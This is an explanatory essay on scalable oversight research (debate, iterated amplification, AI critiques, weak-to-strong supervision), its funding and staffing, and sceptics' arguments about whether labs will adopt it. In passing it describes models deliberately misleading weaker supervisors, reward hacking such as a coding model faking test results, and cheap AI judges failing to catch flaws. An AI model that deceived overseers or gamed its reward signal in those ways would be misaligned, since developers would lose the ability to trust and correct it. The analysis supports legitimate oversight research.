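# Is scalable oversight research wasted if AI labs never adopt it?

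## What scalable oversight research is, and what it means for a lab to adopt it

Scalable oversight is AI safety research into how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. For example, people cannot check a large computer program, or a long proof outside their own field, just by reading it, and AI systems now produce both. Since 2016, researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several universities have proposed methods such as having AI systems debate each other or having one model point out flaws in another's work. Sceptics argue that much of this research is wasted because frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, rarely use it in training. Whether they are right depends a lot on how one defines adoption and waste.

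### How labs train a frontier model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of writing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the data sources as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Nobody has to grade the model's output at this stage, because the text itself contains the right answer. The resulting model can continue a document but does not readily follow instructions.

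Post-training makes a model into an assistant. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Verma (2026) divides post-training into three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, a learned judge scores the model's answers. In the last part, a program scores them, for instance by running a unit test on code the model has written.

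The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The language model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explained in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that the reward model replaces direct human grading because reinforcement learning needs far more trials than people could grade.

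Programs check answers more reliably, but only where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in much of mathematics and coding. For open-ended tasks, developers have turned to rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. Someone breaks quality down into explicit criteria, an AI judge assesses each one, and a formula combines the verdicts into a single reward. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), recent technical reports suggest that developers already use such rewards in large-scale post-training.

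People judge what a good answer looks like when they write example answers, compare answers as raters, choose tests and rubrics, or decide to trust an automated judge. Anthropic uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card's section on the training process covers post-training in one sentence, which gives the aim as matching the values in Claude's constitution, a written account of how the model should behave. Outsiders can therefore see the stages of training but not which reward signals shaped the model's behaviour.

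Automated grading shifts human checking from the model's work to the grader. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes delegation to cheaper AI judges as a rapidly spreading solution, because careful review of every action would cost too much. It also warns that cheap judges are less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. A weak judge makes reward hacking more likely, in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the designers wanted the signal to measure.

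### The problem the research addresses

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described scalable oversight as the problem of training an agent when evaluating its work properly takes too long to do every time. Their example is an office-cleaning robot. Its owner wants a result that would satisfy someone who inspected the room for a few hours, but nobody has hours to spare for every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. It can then score well by hiding the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues asked how to make the best use of limited oversight. One suggestion was to show the agent its true reward on a small fraction of attempts and let it learn which of the quick signals predict that reward, and under what conditions.

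Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) described a harder problem. It defined scalable oversight as the ability to provide reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. A person with enough time could still grade the cleaning robot, but more time may not help when the model has important knowledge that its supervisor lacks, or is deliberately misleading them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Raters could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) stated the aim in its most general form, as having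 a weaker system, either a person or another model, reliably supervise a stronger one.

People easily confuse the cost of oversight with the competence of the overseers, which muddles the debate over adoption. A lab that replaces human raters with an AI judge to save money has addressed the cost, but it may have done nothing about competence.

In 2022 no model broadly outclassed its supervisors, so researchers could not directly study how to oversee one that did. Bowman and colleagues instead used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The researchers pick a task at which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the outcome only at the end. The goal is a method that non-experts could trust on the first attempt, with no expert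 to check them afterwards.

### Four families of methods

In debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two systems see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human decides who won. Training rewards each side for winning. The method depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Counting prime numbers shows how the game could help a judge settle questions too hard to check alone. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob points to it. They keep halving the range until one number remains, and the judge only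 has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the set of problems whose answers such a judge could verify alone. The proof is an analogy and does not show that human judges would do as well. Once trained through debate, a model can answer questions without staging one.

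A second approach breaks a hard task into pieces that people can handle. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies better helpers in the next round. Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, applies much the same idea to grading. A person training a model to write novels would have to read and assess one novel after another. Models that the person has already trained on simpler jobs could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the person would use that material to grade the novel. Each generation of models helps people grade the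 next. This assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it, and Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes in one generation grow into larger ones in the next.

AI-written critiques require a smaller change to the existing pipeline, because human raters stay and get help from a model. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write short criticisms of summaries and showed these to raters. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique notes that the setting is a video game. The rater then only has to confirm the flaw, which is easier than finding it. Raters found about 50% more flaws with this help. However, critiques may leave out flaws, because a model may be able to tell good answers from bad ones and still fail to explain the difference. Saunders and colleagues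 found no clear trend of this gap shrinking as models get larger.

Research on weak-to-strong supervision tries to get good results from a strong model despite a weak supervisor, rather than improving the supervisor. Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, so the hope is that flawed labels are enough to draw out what it knows, and that it will outperform the small model. Burns and colleagues wanted models to generalise beyond human supervision, and they contrasted this with scalable oversight, a term they kept for methods that improve that supervision. The wider sense of the term includes both approaches, since either would let people train a model on work they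 cannot grade.

The usual score for such experiments is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It needs a ceiling, which researchers get by training the large model on correct labels. Later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If a supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the flawed labels. The ratio doesn't show the size of the gap, so a student that gains one point out of a possible two also scores 0.5. Computing PGR requires correct labels, so it can measure progress in the laboratory but not on the tasks that the research is ultimately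 for, where those labels will be missing.

### Four degrees of adoption

A lab adopts a research result when it uses that result in production training, which is the training of the models it releases. Use in internal experiments, testing or regulation does not count as adoption. A lab can adopt a method such as debate fully or only in part.

| Degree | What the lab does | Example with debate |
|---|---|---|
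| Whole protocol | Trains its released models with the complete method | Two copies of the model argue for opposing answers, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward |
| Component | Fits one working part into its own pipeline | A critic from a debate project helps raters to find flaws, with no opponent to reply |
| Idea only | Changes its training because of an insight, without the machinery | Engineers stop relying on one-sided explanations and rewrite a rubric to demand counter-arguments |
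| None | Trains as it would have done without the research | Nothing changes |

A sceptic who says that no lab has adopted debate and a researcher who says that labs already draw on it could both be right, if the sceptic means the whole protocol and the researcher means the idea. Partial adoption is also harder to establish. An outsider might recognise a full debate protocol from a technical report, but an idea leaves fewer traces, and the engineers might have thought of it on their own. For example, labs had ample reason to automate grading to save money, so an AI judge in a pipeline is weak evidence that anyone there took up oversight research.

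### What "wasted" means

Research is wasted, in the sense used here, if it is worth less than the best alternative use of the same people, money and computing power. The value of that alternative is the opportunity cost. Suppose a researcher's year on debate yields three units of benefit, and a year spent improving a lab's existing reward models would have yielded five. The year on debate was wasted, even though it produced something valuable. If the alternative would have yielded only two, the year would not have been wasted, even if no lab ever used the result in training.

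This standard is strict because only the best available option meets it. Most projects in most fields fall short, and how far a project falls short is more informative than whether it does.

Scalable oversight research that no lab adopts can still be useful through the people it trains, or through its option value, which is the value of having a method ready in case labs come to need it. Research can also be wasted even if a lab adopts it. If the lab's own engineers would have found the same technique a month later, the research's counterfactual value is having the technique one month sooner, which has to be weighed against what the researchers could have done instead.

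## How many people and how much money go into scalable oversight

Roughly 30 to 90 people probably work full time on scalable oversight, at a cost of about $15 million to $85 million a year. Nobody publishes either figure, so any estimate has to combine headcounts, conference papers and grant announcements compiled for other purposes. The frontier labs probably account for more than half of the spending, and they disclose almost nothing about it.

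### Researchers by topic

The most detailed headcount comes from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Its compilers went through a year of alignment preprints, forum posts and tweets and sorted the work into research topics. For many topics they also estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time. The website of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety presents the same data as a table. These are the entries closest to scalable oversight, with lab post-training for comparison:

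| Entry | What it covers | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Training stronger models on feedback from weaker ones | 2–20 |
| Supervising AIs improving AIs | Using AI systems to supervise other, stronger systems | 1–10 |
| Debate | AI systems arguing before a judge | No figure |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety method works given enough data and training, including proofs about debate | 5–10 |
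| Synthetic data for alignment | AI-written critiques, preferences and examples used in training | 50–150 |
| Iterative alignment | Post-training at most labs | Over 500 "in some sense" |

The first, second and fourth entries add up to 8–40 FTEs. That sum leaves out debate, for which Arb Research names three researchers and a team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. But the sum also counts some people twice. For example, a paper on scaling laws for scalable oversight appears under both weak-to-strong generalization and supervising AIs.

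Including the whole synthetic data entry would change the total more than any of this, raising it to 58–190. But labs would presumably employ most of those people anyway to save on human labels, so they don't belong in an estimate of what the research costs.

The 500 people in post-training are an even looser category. Arb Research does not explain the words "in some sense", but the obvious reason for them is that post-training teams spend much of their time making products more useful, and only some of that counts as safety work. The figure is a fair guide to how many people work on the techniques labs already use, but not to how many of them are trying to make those techniques safer.

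Arb Research acknowledges that its compilers were not specialists in most of the topics and spent about two hours on each entry. They used only public information, which they say leaves them "off by some additional unknown factor". A tenfold range such as 2–20 is therefore a rough guess, and its midpoint means little.

### Researchers in the whole field

A second approach starts from the size of the field and works down. A directory of organisations working on technical AI safety, compiled in 2025, lists 620 full-time equivalents at active organisations. The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A similar estimate in 2022 was about 300.

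The directory cannot show how many of the 620 work on scalable oversight, because it lists each organisation under a single category. All 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, although Anthropic also has a scalable oversight team. Google DeepMind's 30 fall under miscellaneous research, a category that includes scalable oversight, robustness and jailbreaks. The active organisations in that category have about 210 people, many of whom do not work on oversight.

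The total is also unreliable. It leaves out researchers at universities and companies that do not describe themselves as AI safety organisations, and it includes few Chinese groups. The directory lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but one of the center's researchers put the number at 18. It lists Apart Research, a non-profit, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Undercounting is probably the larger error, since the directory lists only 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI.

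### Scalable oversight's share of conference papers

Paper counts give a better idea of scalable oversight's share of AI safety research. A language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, by subject, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 as AI safety papers and 164 of those (7%) as scalable oversight. Five other safety subjects had more papers: interpretability (657), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286), and safeguards (199). The count runs to mid-2026 and does not yet include that year's NeurIPS.

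If 7% of the 620 people in the directory worked on scalable oversight, that would be about 43 FTEs. This is close to the top of the range from Arb Research's entries, which is mildly reassuring because the two methods have little in common. But the share of papers only approximates the share of people. Much safety work, including preprints, lab reports and blog posts, never reaches these conferences. Scalable oversight is also hard for a classifier to separate from alignment training using abstracts, since a paper on AI judges could reasonably go under either.

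The same dataset shows who leads and funds safety papers in general, but not scalable oversight papers specifically. The MATS training fellowship and the Canadian academic institute Mila led the most papers, with 48 and 46, followed by Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's figure is somewhat inflated because the classifier credited it with some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. The labs come out ahead if we count every paper with at least one author from an organisation, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Lab researchers evidently contribute to a lot of work that others lead, so papers from outside the labs often have a way to reach them.

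Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next most acknowledged philanthropic funder is the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10. But only about 600 of the safety papers have a confirmed link to any known safety organisation or funder, and in 2026 only 150 out of 954 did. Most of the growth has come from researchers the safety field doesn't employ or fund. They could also have spent their time on other work, but safety funders could not simply have moved them to other safety work.

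### Researchers inside labs

Arb Research lists a Scalable Alignment team at Anthropic and an amplified oversight team at Google DeepMind, which uses that term for scalable oversight. It found no named successor to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Arb Research doesn't give the size of either listed team, but it estimates that all safety teams together make up under 5% of staff at each of five large labs, and under 1% at one of them.

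The best available guide to the size of such a team is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it. Two teams of 10 to 25 people would make 20–50 FTEs. Adding the 8–40 from Arb Research's entries gives roughly 30–90. This estimate counts some lab researchers twice, which inflates it, and lacks a figure for debate, which lowers it. Even at the top of the range, scalable oversight would have fewer than one researcher for every five people in post-training.

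### What became of OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI made the largest commitment anyone has made to this kind of research when it set up the Superalignment team in July 2023. It promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to that. Executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets.

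The pledge was also vague from the start. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then reassigned the remaining staff. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. If that is right, an estimate of spending based on the pledge would have been 10 to 20 times too high.

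In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million programme for outside researchers, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Academic labs, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The named research directions included weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight, alongside interpretability, honesty and robustness. Some of the money went to work other than oversight. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) mentions a Fast Grants donation to Neuronpedia, which builds interpretability tools. Oversight researchers therefore received at most $10 million, and probably far less.

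### Philanthropic money

Reported funding for AI safety is now far larger than the amount that reaches scalable oversight. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of grantmakers, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. The digest's 2026 estimates for Coefficient Giving and eight other funders add up to almost $1.8 billion.

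That total is a rough estimate. It counts some money twice because funders give through one another. The $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is double the half-year growth in a running total on its website. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess based on $130 million of grants already made. More importantly, most of these funders spread their AI safety money over many causes. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and other funders on the list support AI welfare research or campaigns to restrict AI development.

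Technical alignment gets a much smaller amount. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12 million in Open Philanthropy grants for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Transformer, a news outlet that Open Philanthropy also funds, did not separate alignment from oversight. Another tally, cited by Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, put technical safety grants that year at $28 million, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks and about $9 million to everything else. By either figure, the field's biggest funder could have spent more than a few million dollars on scalable oversight in 2024 only by neglecting nearly every other kind of alignment research.

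In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research in 21 areas, with a total budget of roughly $40 million, according to Longterm Wiki. An even split would give each area about $1.9 million.

In 2026, a new non-profit called Resolution received what Manifund, a platform for funding research and other projects, calls Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of base funding, plus $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution brings together researchers from UK AISI's alignment team, which had put scalable oversight at the centre of its work, and from Timaeus, which studies how structure forms in neural networks during training. It describes its programme as a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, together with heavy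 investment in automating research. Oversight is presumably one of those bets, and its share of the grant could affect total oversight funding more than every other grant combined.

### Government and industry grants

UK AISI's Alignment Project is the main public source of money for alignment research. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new partners had brought it to £27 million by the time UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million) of that total. Fewer than one in 13 of the more than 800 applications succeeded, and the average award works out at about £450,000.

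How much of this counts as scalable oversight depends on how broadly one defines the term, but the share is modest judging by three projects that UK AISI picked out to illustrate the range. One applies the economics of incentives to AI systems, and another tries to make the outcome of training more predictable. Only the third, run by Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, clearly resembles scalable oversight, because one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

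The people who set up the funding would probably count more work as scalable oversight. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explained how UK AISI's alignment team planned to break reliable oversight into smaller problems and pay many researchers to work on them. For example, a debate protocol might reward honesty in theory but still fail because a model avoids exploring the behaviour that training is meant to reward. Pfau wanted to fund work in learning theory that could rule this out. Such a grant contributes to scalable oversight even if its title doesn't mention oversight.

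UK AISI had said that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but it now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely that year, though other academic grants should follow.

Smaller industry programmes add little. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, runs a safety fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, one of which is for scalable oversight of networks of AI agents. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits per project for safety research on models that anyone can download.

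### An estimate of yearly spending

Turning these sums into a yearly figure takes several assumptions, and different ones would change the answer a lot.

Resolution has not said how long its grant should last, so the calculation assumes three years. In the low case, scalable oversight receives 10% of the base grant, as one of many research areas. In the high case, it receives half of the full grant, assuming the researchers from UK AISI continue their old agenda. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution. Adding the $40 million from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call brings the total to $76 million, which the calculation spreads over two years. The low case counts 7% of this total, matching scalable oversight's share of conference papers, and the high case counts 20% to allow for the broader definition. For the labs, the calculation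 uses 20 to 50 people at $500,000 to $1 million each, including salary, overheads and ordinary computing.

| Source of spending | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $108m ÷ 3 × 10% = $3.6m | $160m ÷ 3 × 50% = $26.7m |
| Alignment Project and 2025 call | $76m ÷ 2 × 7% = $2.7m | $76m ÷ 2 × 20% = $7.6m |
| Teams inside labs | 20 × $0.5m = $10m | 50 × $1m = $50m |
| **Total per year** | **$16.3m** | **$84.3m** |

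The calculation leaves out UK AISI's own staff, academics on ordinary university funding and the smaller grant programmes, so the low case is probably too low. The high case would be right only if nearly every assumption erred in the same direction. Funding from outside the labs is between $6 million and $34 million, less than 2% of the $1.8 billion that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts for AI safety in 2026.

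The lab figure is the largest in both columns and has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that much of the company's internal alignment effort goes into scalable methods, but it gives no budget, headcount or definition of "scalable". Google discloses little more. Arb Research found that Google DeepMind spent £1.3 billion in 2024, but that figure covers the whole company and excludes most of the cost, such as the computing power for its Gemini models.

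Computing costs could make the estimate badly wrong. A lab that tested debate by training a frontier-sized model with it might spend more on that one experiment than on a year of its oversight team's salaries, and outsiders would learn of it only if the lab chose to publish. The history of the Superalignment team suggests that labs seldom give oversight researchers that much computing power, but that evidence comes from one company in 2023 and 2024.

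## The sceptics' case

Sceptics think much of the money spent on scalable oversight, probably $15 million to $85 million a year, would do more good elsewhere, but they disagree about why. Some expect the methods to fail on frontier models. Others expect labs to ignore the methods, and still others expect labs to develop them for profit without help from safety researchers. These reasons are easy to confuse, but the last two can't both be true of the same lab and method.

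### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the case looks like this:

1. Results on small models do not carry over to the training of frontier models.
2. Frontier labs do not adopt the methods in production training.
3. The same people, money and computing power could do a lot of good elsewhere.
4. Research that no lab adopts has little value.

Therefore, scalable oversight research is wasted.

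Sceptics often state premise 3 more strongly, as the claim that better uses of the effort exist. That version assumes the conclusion, because research counts as wasted exactly when the best alternative is worth more. Sceptics should use premise 3 only to state how much good the alternative would do, and use the other premises to show that oversight research does less.

A simple inequality shows how the premises fit together. Let p be the chance that the research leads a lab to adopt a method it would otherwise have lacked, and A the benefit of that adoption. Let R be the benefit that the research brings with or without adoption, such as trained researchers, and B the benefit of the best alternative. The research is wasted if

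p × A + R < B

Option value is already part of p × A, since it is the chance that a lab will need and use the method later, multiplied by what that use would be worth.

Suppose adoption would be worth 100 units, the side benefits are worth 1 and the best alternative is worth 5. With a 2% chance of adoption, the research is worth 3 units, which is less than the alternative, so it is wasted. With a 5% chance, it is worth 6 units, so it is not wasted. A sceptic therefore has to show that future adoption is very unlikely, and little adoption so far is only part of the evidence for that.

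The conclusion needs premises 3 and 4, but only one of premises 1 and 2. If no lab will ever use a method, whether it would have worked makes no difference to training. If the method fails on frontier models, a lab gains nothing by adopting it. Either premise 1 or premise 2 is therefore enough to bring p × A close to zero. Premises 3 and 4 are both needed because research with no effect on training could still be worthwhile if it had large side benefits or if the researchers had nothing better to do.

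The argument also works only if "adopt" means the same thing in premises 2 and 4. If it means training with a whole protocol, premise 2 looks strong, because *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production. But premise 4 then looks weak, because a lab could still benefit from a component or an idea. If "adopt" includes taking up ideas, premise 4 is more plausible, but premise 2 is hard to establish because ideas leave few traces.

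### Will the methods work?

One doubt is about using AI assistants to judge other AI systems, as in iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, where each generation of models helps people to supervise the next. Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, argued in a 2023 post, *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, that the case for a system's safety risked becoming circular, because it depends on the safety of the assistant that helped to check the system. He compared this to a proof by induction without a base case. Even if every safe assistant could produce a safe successor, someone would still have to build the first safe assistant, and he did not think anyone had.

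Supporters of these methods would look for the base case in models weak enough for people to check directly. That answers part of the objection, but good behaviour under inspection doesn't prove that a model will behave well as an assistant. Debate is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't require either debater to be honest, but it still depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

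Other sceptics doubt the experiments more than the theory. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI rather than human feedback, says that earlier work found benefits from debate only in toy settings, tasks where the judge lacked information, or tests without training. Its own training results are more encouraging, but it leaves open whether they extend to tasks without checkable answers.

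For sceptics who expect scalable oversight methods to fail, wider adoption would make matters worse. A lab that trained a powerful model with a broken method might trust the model more than it should.

That worry is a form of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, as when drivers with seat belts go faster. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "false sense of security problem", in which alignment work may persuade people that the risks are low, so they skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. In 2024 a critic applied this argument to Google DeepMind's experiments with weak models judging stronger ones. The critic argued that if debate removed the visible symptoms of a deeper problem, labs and governments would feel less pressure to find the problem or to slow down. Officials who saw several lab safety teams working on the same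 approach might also conclude that experts considered it good enough.

A defender of the research replied that the same argument would count against safety measures in most fields, where engineers have added them without worrying about risk compensation and risks have fallen anyway. The critic answered that AI differs from cars because people can build AI systems without understanding them, and a single failure could be irreversible. The most worrying systems are also so general that it is hard to be sure anyone has anticipated every serious failure, and unexpected problems may arise inside the system itself. These differences are real, but they show only that risk compensation could outweigh the benefits of debate research, and the critic did not estimate how likely that is.

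This objection applies even to unadopted research, because publications and the existence of safety teams could be enough to cause false reassurance even if no lab trains with debate. R would then be negative, and the research would be worse than wasted.

### Will labs use them?

Even a method that works may never reach production training. It might slow training down, use more computing power or produce a model that customers like less. A lab that accepts these drawbacks could fall behind competitors that don't.

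The essay *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, where p(doom) means the probability of an AI catastrophe, starts from the differences between labs. Some test their models at length before release, while others release early with fewer checks. As an example of how caution can be expensive, the essay cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which prevents federal contractors from using its products. But that example concerns a company's general stance on safety and doesn't show what it would cost to train with a particular oversight method.

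If only cautious labs adopt a costly method, the models that most need better supervision will go without it. But a method that only one of three leading labs used would still have some value, and perhaps a great deal if that lab went on to build the most capable model.

Even on this version of the sceptics' case, poor uptake might be a reason to do different oversight research rather than less of it. If labs reject debate because it doubles the cost of training, researchers could stop studying debate, or they could look for a version that adds 5%. To argue against the whole field, a sceptic would have to show that no version would be cheap enough.

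### Will labs develop them anyway?

Other sceptics have more faith in the labs' commercial incentives. A commenter on Krueger's post argued that profit-seeking companies will prioritise supervising superhuman models as soon as the problem becomes tractable. In their view, human labels will stop improving models at some point, and whoever finds a better training signal will have a better product. The commenter saw no reason for alignment researchers to do this work early when other safety problems have no commercial sponsor. They made an exception for supervision aimed specifically at human values, such as judging what is good for people's wellbeing, because companies might neglect it.

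Alignment researchers raised the same question about alignment as a whole in an older exchange. If trillion-dollar companies are already trying hard to make their systems do what they want, an extra researcher adds little, and the most useful work is in areas the companies have no reason to fund.

In *Bronson Schoen's Shortform*, Schoen similarly advises people who join a lab because they worry about safety to prioritise work that its capabilities teams, which try to make models better at tasks in general, would not do anyway. Schoen's main example is reward hacking, which increasingly makes models less useful as well as less safe. A capabilities team will probably respond by adjusting training environments until the bad behaviour is no longer visible, and Schoen wants safety researchers to avoid simply repeating that process.

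The example also shows the limits of commercial incentives. Companies lose money over faults that customers notice. If a coding model fakes its test results, users complain and the lab has to fix the problem. If the model leaves a subtle weakness that neither the customer nor the lab ever finds, the lab loses no sales. Scalable oversight is supposed to catch faults that people miss, so it matters most where labs have the least financial reason to work on it. Labs still have a weak incentive to find hidden faults, because some come to light later when software breaks or attackers get in.

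### Labs cannot both ignore a method and develop it

In this version of their case, sceptics accept that labs will adopt scalable oversight but argue that labs would have had the method without safety researchers' work. That puts p close to zero in the inequality, and the argument doesn't rely on premise 2.

A sceptic's claims that labs won't use scalable oversight and that they will develop it for use are compatible only if they concern different methods or different dates. For example, if no lab will use debate in 2028, then no lab will have developed it for use that year.

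Oversight research could be wasted for different reasons depending on the method. A lab might build AI critics on its own because they make human raters faster, and never train with full debate because it costs too much. Research on critics would then be redundant, and research on debate would go unused. This position is coherent, but sceptics have to argue it method by method. There could also be methods that labs would use but not develop themselves, and research on those would not be wasted.

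The claims could also apply at different times. Labs may see no need for new methods while human raters can still grade most work, and develop them once the raters fall behind. Early research would then be useful because it saves time. Suppose a lab starting from nothing would need 18 months to get a method working, and published research cuts this to six months. The lab would then have better supervision a year earlier, during a period when human raters already can't keep up with its models. A sceptic would have to argue that this year matters little, or that the early research will be out of date by the time labs need it.

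A sceptic who doesn't know what labs will do could use both claims without contradiction by offering them as alternatives. Either labs want a method and will develop it themselves, or they don't want it and will never use it. In both cases, safety researchers change nothing. But this argument overlooks a possibility.

| Would a lab's commercial teams develop the method? | Would the lab use it if it were ready? | What safety research adds |
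|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | At most an earlier or better version |
| No | Yes | The method itself |
| No | No | Side benefits such as trained researchers |

The middle row describes a method that is hard to invent but easy to install. It might take five years of research, with no guarantee of success, and then a month of engineering. A lab in a close race may refuse to fund the research, especially if competitors could copy the result, but still be happy to do the engineering. The sceptic's argument, which allows only two alternatives, works only if few methods are like this.

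The claim that labs will develop oversight methods for profit also makes the lack of documented cases weaker evidence that labs aren't using them. If the methods make models more profitable, labs have a commercial reason to keep quiet about using them.

### Is it capabilities research?

Krueger's post is best known for a different complaint, that scalable oversight looks "mostly like capabilities research". Researchers often motivate scalable oversight with the example of an AI chief executive, whose decisions no person could properly evaluate. Krueger thought nobody should try to build one. He wanted researchers to make AI systems reliable at simpler tasks that people feel able to judge without AI help, and to seek broad agreement against going further. On this view, a method for training models on tasks beyond human judgement mainly helps to build systems that should not exist.

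He did see one use for AI-assisted oversight within those limits. A lab could have people judge a system twice, once unaided and once with help from AI, and deploy it only if they judged it safe both times. The assistance would then be an extra check on work that people can already assess.

One commenter replied that the danger comes from building models as competent as a chief executive, whatever job anyone gives them. If such models are going to exist, people will want some of them to do complex work safely. The commenter preferred a norm against training such capable models. Krueger answered that the two norms could support each other, since a society worried enough to adopt one would probably adopt the other. They disagreed mostly about which norm was achievable, and a sceptic who thinks neither is achievable gets little from Krueger's argument.

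*Safeguarding the Safeguards* states a more general version of this objection, which it calls the relative progress problem. Some alignment work may advance capabilities more than it advances safeguards. The objection can apply even to a project that makes models safer, because it depends on the balance between the two and on whether faster capabilities progress leaves less time to solve the remaining problems.

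Krueger also said that people should treat the usual defence of such work, "If we don't, someone else will", with extreme caution. It stops being true at certain tipping points, because one researcher's refusal can help to establish a norm. These points differ between kinds of research, so a defence that works for one project may fail for another.

The commenter who expected companies to solve the problem for profit used nearly the same prediction to argue against doing the research. Both uses are legitimate, because if labs would have the method on the same day anyway, safety researchers who develop it do no good but don't speed up AI progress either. So a sceptic can't say that the research is redundant and also that it dangerously speeds things up, unless it brings the method forward, in which case it brings the safety benefits forward too.

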